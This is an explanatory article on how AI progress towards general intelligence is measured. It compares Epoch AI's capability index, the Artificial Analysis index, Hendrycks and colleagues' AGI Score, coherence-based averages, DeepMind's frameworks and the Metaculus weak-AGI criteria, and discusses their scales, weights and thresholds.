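The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. If Epoch added 50 to every capability and every difficulty, each difference C − D would stay the same, and so would each predicted score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Temperature scales have the same two free choices, and the Celsius scale fixes both by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100.

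Epoch fixes its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Ho and colleagues had used a different convention. They gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The conversion is therefore roughly

index = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81).

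GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 on the older scale, which converts to 125. Epoch's more recent estimate, from a larger set of results, is 126.

An index value of 130 means only that a model is about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The values look like IQs, but they don't show where a model ranks in a population, as an IQ of 130 does by placing a person above about 98% of people. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI calls its absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

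### Where the leading models stand

The first seven values below come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The other five are from 23 October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Developer | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | 130, by definition |
| o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150, by definition |
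| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

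Small differences in the table mean little. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so its lead of less than a point over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be due to chance. Scores also change after publication, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds a model or a result. At the time of Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Both had gained two or three points by late October.

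The index is more useful for following progress over several years. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without long chains of reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its trend line for reasoning models is based on releases up to June 2026. Extended to late October, the line reaches 167, with a 90% range of 164 to 173 for the next record-setting model. The leading models actually scored 169. This is only one successful prediction, over four months, but most individual benchmarks saturate too soon to allow even one such prediction.

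Claims that progress suddenly changed pace need more caution. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method of finding accelerations on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady, it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average. A separate measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete, also sped up in 2024, though by 40% and in October. This makes a real change that year more likely than the index alone would suggest.

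### One ability or several

The method assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity, but the assumption works better than one might expect. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Human abilities are correlated in a similar way.

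Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that explains the most variation between models, then a second that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation. It gave positive weights of similar size to tests of science, coding and mathematics, so it closely resembles the index.

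The second component was much smaller and of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing office tasks, and low if they were good at interpreting video and solving advanced mathematics problems. When the researcher showed a colleague this list of strengths and weaknesses, the colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

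Half of the variation is a lot for one component to explain. The other half includes some noise but may also reflect real differences between models. The estimate is also uncertain because the analysis filled in many models' missing results from those of similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Newer models still have different strengths. Epoch also publishes versions of the index for particular fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall, so the general figure would have misled a software company choosing between the two.

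### Why everything may rise together

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Release dates may have the same effect on AI models. Suppose that two skills have nothing in common, and that developers improve each by 10 points a year through separate work. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 5, independently for the two skills. If the models come out evenly over three years, the trend contributes a variance of 30²/12 = 75 to each skill and the scatter contributes 5² = 25. The correlation between the skills is then

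75/(75 + 25) = 0.75.

This is close to the figure Epoch found, even though the skills here are completely unrelated. Among models released within the same six months, the trend's variance would be only 5²/12, or about 2, and the correlation would fall to 0.08. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly with one another. Comparing only models of the same age would be a better test, but there are few such models and their scores are often close together.

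Epoch's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict text from the web and beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

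The difference matters for general AI because, in the deep world, a high score on 41 benchmarks is good evidence of how a model would do on a 42nd that no developer has thought of. In the contingent world, the score is evidence only about tasks that developers have prepared for, and the leading model might be a Crammer that has studied thousands more past papers.

The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, though training on these data might also improve other skills. An experiment could check whether the general index predicts models' scores on an unusual test, but it is hard to say which tests are unusual because nobody outside the companies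 knows what the models saw in training.

A model from the contingent world could still do a great deal. If developers can afford to prepare it for almost every job that people want done, its customers may never notice the difference unless a new kind of job appears and the model can't learn it without further training by its developer.

### Adding people to the scale

A common scale would be much more useful for judging general AI if it included people, but the one-number formula makes this very difficult. If a model has a higher capability than a person, the formula predicts that the model will do better on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty or slope. In practice, a model can beat people on one benchmark and lose to them on another, so no single pair of capability numbers fits both results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, able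 people without training in the subject scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 95%. On abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people score almost perfectly, and many models with good science scores have done much worse.

Researchers outside Epoch dealt with this in 2026 by rebuilding the index with four scales, each for a different ability. Benchmarks draw on these abilities in different proportions. The researchers named each scale after the benchmarks that dominated it: abstract reasoning (which they called fluid intelligence), scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and old question-answering tests. They also included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

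At the end of August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models scored above every human group on the science scale. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. In abstract reasoning, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. On the old question-answering tests, people scored higher only because nobody had tested recent models on them.

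This describes how models compare with people much better than one number could, but the data are sparse. The researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and at first their calculation gave a different answer each time they ran it. They had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person in abstract reasoning. The science result should also be read with caution, because the tests reward recall across a whole field, which no individual scientist has, more than the ability to do research.

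### Why equal steps need not be equal gains

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The formula makes these gains equal only in that both multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that factor is e, or about 2.7.

The same results would fit a very different scale. Let M = e^(C/10) stand for a model's capability and B = e^(D/10) for a benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, the formula becomes

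expected score = M/(M + B).

A model at 150 on the old scale has an M 2.7 times the B of a benchmark at 140, so its expected score is still 2.7/3.7, or 73%. Every other prediction and the ranking of the models also stay the same. But a steady gain of 14 points a year on the old scale becomes a fourfold increase each year on the new one. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends on the choice of scale, and benchmark results can't show which scale is right.

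*General capability*, an essay on how to plot AI progress, makes this criticism by comparing the index with IQ. An increase in IQ from 85 to 100 need not reflect the same gain in intelligence as an increase from 115 to 130, because the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The essay calls the trait the index measures a "funhouse mirror" of capability. It adds that benchmarks depend on the models they measure, because designers tend to write new tests around tasks that current models do poorly on. The set of tasks therefore changes along with the models.

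Even if everyone accepts Epoch's scale, equal steps on it can have very different practical effects. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks like those on the benchmark of difficulty 140, and one failure ruins the job. A model that improves from 140 to 150 raises its chance of finishing the job from one in a million to one in 500, which is still too low to be useful to an employer. A model that improves from 170 to 180 raises its chance from 38% to 70%. Modest gains on the index may also correspond to large changes in the length of tasks a model can do. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a 5-point gain roughly doubled the length of the tasks in METR's measure. If that relation held, a 20-point gain would make the tasks 16 times as long, going from tasks that take people an hour to tasks that take them two working days.

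### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known alternative is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people who buy or use them. Earlier versions of the index were weighted averages of tests that the company ran itself. Giving every model the same tests under the same conditions avoids the gaps that Epoch has to fill, but it costs more and makes it harder to include old models.

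The two indexes agree on the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. This agreement supports the ranking but is weak evidence that either index measures general ability, because both rely on similar kinds of tests.

Scores from different versions of an average are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index in September 2026, but in November it described the model as level with one that scored 57, probably because a new version of the index had different tests. An average can also hide a decline in one area. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the company's separate coding index, mainly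 because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about software.

### Choosing a threshold

Neither index includes a threshold for general AI, and Epoch's formula provides no way to set one. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new AI systems from older ones, not to compare AI systems with people. A record score therefore doesn't show how far a system is from general AI.

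Epoch's staff have tested how well models at the top of the index do Epoch's own work. In October they gave six leading models 11 tasks from their jobs, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. Hong and colleagues report that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They did well on coding and data analysis but were worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Mantell and Stewart say that no model reliably met Epoch's standard for its work. In November, Hong found that the new leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard for employees.

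The trials show that a model can have the highest index value and still be unable to replace the people who calculate it. However, one research group's standards do not define general AI, and many educated adults would also fail to meet them.

A score on the index is an unreliable threshold for general AI because the same model's score can change over time. Suppose two people betting on when general AI would arrive had agreed in September on a threshold of 169. GPT-6 Astra would have fallen short with its first score of 166 but reached the threshold by late October, when its score was 169. To avoid this, the bettors would have to specify a version of the index and a date for reading it, and they would still have no reason to choose 169 over 160 or 200.

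The bettors could instead set the threshold by testing a sample of educated adults on the benchmarks. Since people and models have such different strengths, they would need a separate human score for each ability. They would also have to decide whether a model that is worse than people at puzzles can make up for it by knowing more science than any person.

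## The AGI Score: human ability tests applied to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues base their scale on human abilities, rather than adding people to a scale built for AI models. They count an AI as general if its mental abilities are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they adapted the tasks psychologists use to measure human abilities and sorted them into ten areas worth 10% each. The total is the AGI Score, and a machine that scores 100% counts as general AI.

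### A map of human abilities

The ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying abilities that explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together. Suppose people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but neither score is a good predictor of how well they rotate shapes in their heads. Then vocabulary and history probably draw on one ability and shape rotation on another.

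Cattell separated the ability to solve new problems from the knowledge a person has built up, and his student Horn added further abilities. In 1993, Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test results. The theory that combines their work has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom.

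Since about 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have followed this theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Kevin McGrew, a member of the group, helped combine earlier theories into it, but the group also refers readers to psychologists who dispute parts of it.

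### How a machine earns points

The table gives a sample task from each area and the points, out of 10, that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded to two OpenAI models.

| Area | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying eight bags | 4 | 10 |
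| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story read two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
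| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each area divides into narrower abilities worth one to six points, and the rules for earning points vary. In history, a machine gets one point for the top grade on one of four Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, and two points for the top grade on two. Further top grades earn nothing extra, because the score is meant to reflect what one educated person knows.

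Four of the reasoning points depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the candidate works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and supplies the missing piece. The machine attempts them once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. In each format it gets one point for reaching the human median, or two for reaching the 90th percentile.

To test long-term memory storage, the examiner shows the machine something, such as a phone number or a film, and then gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The examiner then opens a new session, so that the machine can't look back through the conversation, and asks about what it was shown.

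For the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can set and mark by hand, using the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. Where they mention a benchmark, such as more than 95% on GSM8K for arithmetic, they also want checks that the machine hasn't memorised the answers. This approach should keep the score usable after particular questions leak. But they accept that two examiners can give the same model different scores, so anyone betting on the AGI Score would have to name the examiner as well as the pass mark.

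### What GPT-5 gained and what it lacked

GPT-5 scored 57 points, more than twice GPT-4's total, but its scores varied widely across abilities. It earned 29 of a possible 30 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage. A user who gave either model an address in one session could not get it back in a new session days later. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to general AI, since the user has to explain everything again each time.

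At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 were for tasks involving pictures or sound, neither of which the assessed version of GPT-4 could handle. GPT-5's speed score didn't improve, partly because time spent "thinking" counts against a model.

No 2026 model seems to have a published AGI Score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. They had written in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and that year has passed with no new score to compare with the prediction. GPT-5's 57% is therefore an old figure, and by late October 2026 the model was 19 points behind the leaders on Epoch's index.

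A low score doesn't mean that a model is harmless or has little economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, and that an AI able to engineer a pandemic virus or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI.

### Choosing an average

Crammer, the machine that trained on every past exam paper, averaged 81 by scoring 90 on nine exams and zero on the tenth. The AGI Score has the same weakness, because it adds up scores from ten areas and a strength in one can make up for a failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a model with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be severely limited. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

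Another remedy is a different average. The usual one, the arithmetic mean, adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the whole result to zero. Both belong to a family called generalised means. For scores s₁ to s₁₀,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10]^(1/p).

The lower p is, the more a weak area pulls down the overall score. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

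| Average | Nine areas at 90, one at 0 | Nine areas at 90, one at 10 | All ten areas at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 81 | 82 | 70 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 72 | 70 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The machine with one weak area, at 10, scores higher than the even machine on the first two averages and lower on the others. No calculation can determine which machine is closer to general AI, because that depends on how much the weak area matters.

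However, the choice of average doesn't affect whether a machine has reached AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. No area can score above 100%, so each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten areas do. The choice does affect how far from AGI a failing machine appears to be. It would also affect the verdict if the pass mark were lowered to 80%, because Crammer would pass by the arithmetic mean but fail by the geometric mean.

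### A score that punishes gaps

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that the arithmetic mean hides failures. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable memory, so a weakness in one area can limit others. Fourati averages M(p), the generalized mean of the area scores with exponent p, over every p from −1 to 1, because any single value of p would be hard to defend.

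This cuts GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. GPT-5 scores 58% when p is 1 (the calculation uses a total one point above the 57% in the table). Its score falls to 50% when p is 0.5, 16% when p is 0, and practically zero when p is −0.5.

A geometric mean is normally zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down when p is negative. If a zero counted as 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its final score would be about 36% rather than 24%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so the difference between the two final scores comes from the choice of replacement value.

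Fourati also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, but the new measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. GPT-5's low score on the new measure therefore mostly reflects its zero in that one area, which the profile already shows.

As support, Fourati notes that the results resemble scores on difficult reasoning tests. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard version of BIG-bench. This is weak support, because these percentages depend on how hard the test designers made the questions, and GPT-5 would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

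The measure can be applied to any set of scores, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% on 17 ordinary benchmarks. This doesn't show that it is far ahead of GPT-5, because the 17 benchmarks don't test long-term memory storage and so produced no zero. GPT-5.1, which took the same tests, scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. That one result lowers its harmonic mean from 28% to 11%, even though most educated adults would probably also score about zero. An average this sensitive to low scores makes sense only if a low score means the machine can't do something ordinary people can.

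Using a geometric mean also makes sense only if every area is essential. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. An inability to learn anything new is a much better reason to deny that a machine is general. A sensible rule would set minimum scores for the few essential areas and let strengths offset weaknesses in the rest, but somebody would have to decide which areas are essential.

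### Why every total needs weights

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence without a human list of abilities. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate, where an environment is anything, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is

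Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent needs to do well in a great many to score highly.

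This appears to remove human judgment, but the shortest program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose that a maze takes 10 bits and a card game 13 in one language, and that the lengths are the other way round in another. In the first language, the maze counts 2³, or eight, times as much as the card game, and in the second it counts an eighth as much. An agent that is good only at mazes would beat one that is good only at cards in the first language and lose in the second. Legg and Hutter's formula still needs someone to choose the weights, and the person does so by choosing a language. (It is also impossible to compute K in general, so nobody can use the formula directly as a test.)

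The AGI Score's weights are at least easy to see. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10% for every area to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 28% and the other areas for 8% each, GPT-5 would score 46%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, it would score 68%. As with averages, changing the weights doesn't affect what it takes to reach 100%, as long as no area has a weight of zero.

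Under equal weighting, an ability's share of the score also depends on how the list is divided. School subjects fill three of the ten areas, so they get 30% of the marks. A designer could instead merge them into one area called "education" and split memory storage into separate areas for facts, events and skills. The areas would still have equal weights, but GPT-5 would score much lower.

### When a human test measures something else

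Short tests work on people because human abilities are correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI abilities may not be, which is one reason they give reasoning no more weight than any other area. But the theory's ten areas rest on the same kind of evidence, since psychologists grouped the tests by how scores vary from one person to another. Nobody has shown that the abilities of machines fall into the same groups.

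GPT-4's profile has combinations of scores that would be very strange in a person. It got full marks for working memory in text and none for reasoning. When people repeat a list of words, they have to hold it in mind, and the same limited capacity restricts how well they reason. A language model still has the list in the text it is processing, so the task is closer to copying from a page. GPT-4 also got full marks for writing and zero for recognising letters, whereas an adult who couldn't find the missing letter in "do_r" couldn't write an essay. GPT-4 scored zero on letters because it processes text in chunks that often contain several of them.

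One reply is that the list doesn't have to work as a diagnosis. If a machine can remember a story for two days, it has that ability, however it works inside. Burnell and colleagues take this position in their own framework, which covers what a system can accomplish but not how. The reply is sound, but it gives up much of what makes human tests useful. A checklist supports conclusions only about the items on it, so an employer would still have to find out separately whether a machine that scored 100% could learn the job.

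Hendrycks and colleagues hope to find out whether machines have the underlying abilities or rely on substitutes for them. Their main safeguard is to vary the questions. If a model's score drops when an examiner rewords a problem, the model had probably learned that particular problem rather than the skill it was meant to test.

### Notebooks and search engines

A machine can also make up for a missing ability with a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two. Developers compensate for poor long-term memory by putting everything the model might need, sometimes a program's entire code, into the text it reads before answering. Since models invent facts, developers also let them search for answers. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding invented facts, because the rules for that test ban searching.

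People use notebooks and search engines too, and looking up a tax rate doesn't make an accountant less competent. A company that uses a machine for accounting will care whether the accounts are right. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that separating a model from the software around it is becoming impractical, and that testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs.

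They admit that letting a model use tools creates problems of its own. The model would count as more intelligent whenever someone gave it better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search.

Whether a tool can replace an ability depends on the job. Search works well for finding a published tax rate, but it doesn't help with what a colleague prefers or why last month's plan failed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that feeding a model ever more text is expensive and stops working once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They are probably right to treat memory differently from facts. But they ban external tools such as web search from the memory tests without saying whether a chatbot's built-in store of notes about its user counts as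 external. Up to 10 points could depend on how the examiner decides.

### Whether people would score 100%

The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults would fall short of 100%. Full marks for reasoning require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, which only about one person in ten in the comparison population reaches. Full marks in algebra and geometry require the level of state and national school competitions. A perfect score also requires top grades on several Advanced Placement exams, each of which typically puts a pupil in about the top fifth of those who take the exam.

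Some requirements make little sense for people. Three points are for generating pictures and short videos, such as a bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people can imagine simple scenes but usually need tools to show a complicated one, so they include the task as a stand-in for imagination. A deaf adult could score at most 88%, losing 10 points for auditory processing and two for remembering sounds.

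Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, and that a college degree doesn't imply this. Their threshold is therefore well above what their own definition would ordinarily be taken to mean. A machine that scored 95% might be more able and more versatile than nearly everyone who grades it, and it still wouldn't count as general AI. The test is thus likely to fail some machines that should pass. If a machine did reach 100%, however, critics could object to little except the list of abilities tested.

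Researchers could find a fairer threshold by giving all the tests to a few hundred educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues use human results to set some of the pass marks, such as those for transcribing speech, but they give no total score for any group of people. If the median adult scored 75%, that figure would be a better candidate for human level than 100%. But the verdict would then depend again on how the areas are weighted and averaged, because a machine could reach the threshold while scoring far lower in some areas than in others.

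### DeepMind's two frameworks

Human baselines are central to Google DeepMind's approach. Morris and colleagues there proposed the Levels of AGI, which compare systems with skilled adults but don't specify which tasks to use. Burnell and colleagues set out to fill that gap in March 2026. They say earlier proposals, including the AGI Score, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

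Their list also has ten entries: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own mental processes, such as knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting impulses.

The two lists overlap considerably but weight abilities very differently. Burnell and colleagues treat general and specialist knowledge as one part of memory, while the AGI Score gives school subjects 30%. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but the AGI Score gives only two points for understanding other people's beliefs and includes some other social skills in various areas. Speed is worth 10% of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware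 and network connections.

| | AGI Score | Levels of AGI | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Ten areas from a theory of human intelligence | Most mental tasks, with no fixed list | Ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience |
| Level | 100%, meaning mastery of every area | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | A percentile for each faculty, with no total |
| Human baseline | A separate pass mark for each task | Adults with the relevant skill | Representative adults with upper secondary education |

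The baseline can matter as much as the percentile. Most adults can't program, so a system could beat the median member of DeepMind's representative sample at programming and still be useless to a software company. "Levels of AGI" would require it to match the median programmer.

To apply the 2026 framework, researchers would give a system and a large sample of people the same tests for each faculty and plot the share of people the system outperforms in each one. The result is a profile like the ones Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, except that a score means the same thing in every faculty. The 60th percentile in memory or in reasoning, for example, means that the system did better than 60% of the sample.

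Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system whose profile is above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample and probably do well in many real settings. A system below the median in any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". This standard is strict even for people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are in fact correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be just one in 11, assuming normally distributed scores. The other ten would have a significant cognitive weakness by this rule. A machine that matched an ordinary adult, including one or two faculties in which that person was below the median, would therefore fail to qualify.

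So far the framework has produced no scores. In March, Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three invented systems, because good tests don't yet exist for much of the list. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues say have the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest closed in April 2026 and Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June, but by early December no profile of a real model seems to have appeared.

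## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

If a system must meet every condition on a list to count as general AI, the rule needs no weights or averages. Anthony (2020) wrote the best-known such list for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened on 18 January that year. Its four conditions are a Turing test and three benchmarks, so the question combines the two main ways of deciding whether general AI has arrived. About 1,800 people have forecast when a system will meet all four.

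According to Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), an earlier version of the same page, the system must be able to

- reliably pass a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data; and
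- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all four tasks. The question describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person, which is doubtful for the SAT, because three quarters of the students who take it score below the 75th percentile.

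A public demonstration would settle the question, as would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can do all four tasks. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, so a vote in 2028 could put the arrival of weakly general AI in 2026.

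### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano. If "narrow" replaces "wide", "it" means the door. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about pianos and doors to tell which is meant. These puzzles are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who published an early example in 1972. Hector Levesque later proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test, partly because a program can't pass by changing the subject.

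WinoGrande, the example set in the question, has about 44,000 puzzles. Its designers tried to remove any that a program could solve from word associations alone. People get about 94% right, and guessing gets 50%.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had met three of the four conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schema test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The claim about GPT-3 is doubtful because, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on the original, much smaller set of schemas but only 78% on WinoGrande, where GPT-4 later scored 87.5%.

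Newer models have almost certainly passed 90%. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used before Epoch AI changed the units, WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a model's expected score reaches 90% when its capability is

ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, which correspond to expected scores of 86% and 93%. The leading models of late 2026 are well above GPT-5.

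### The SAT and the ten-exam limit

The mathematics section of the SAT has a maximum score of 800, and the 75th percentile was 600 in 2016. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700. The testers gave GPT-4 images only where a question needed them and typed text otherwise, so the run didn't follow the Metaculus rule about page images. This hardly matters now, because models routinely read photographed pages, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics.

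The limit on training data, which guards against contamination, is a bigger obstacle to a formal pass. Developers may use as many other mathematics problems as they like, as long as these are arguably distinct from SAT exams. But language models train on large parts of the web, where people have posted far more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to count the exams in it. Testing a model on a new exam in the same style would show whether it can do the mathematics, but the old exams would still be in its training data.

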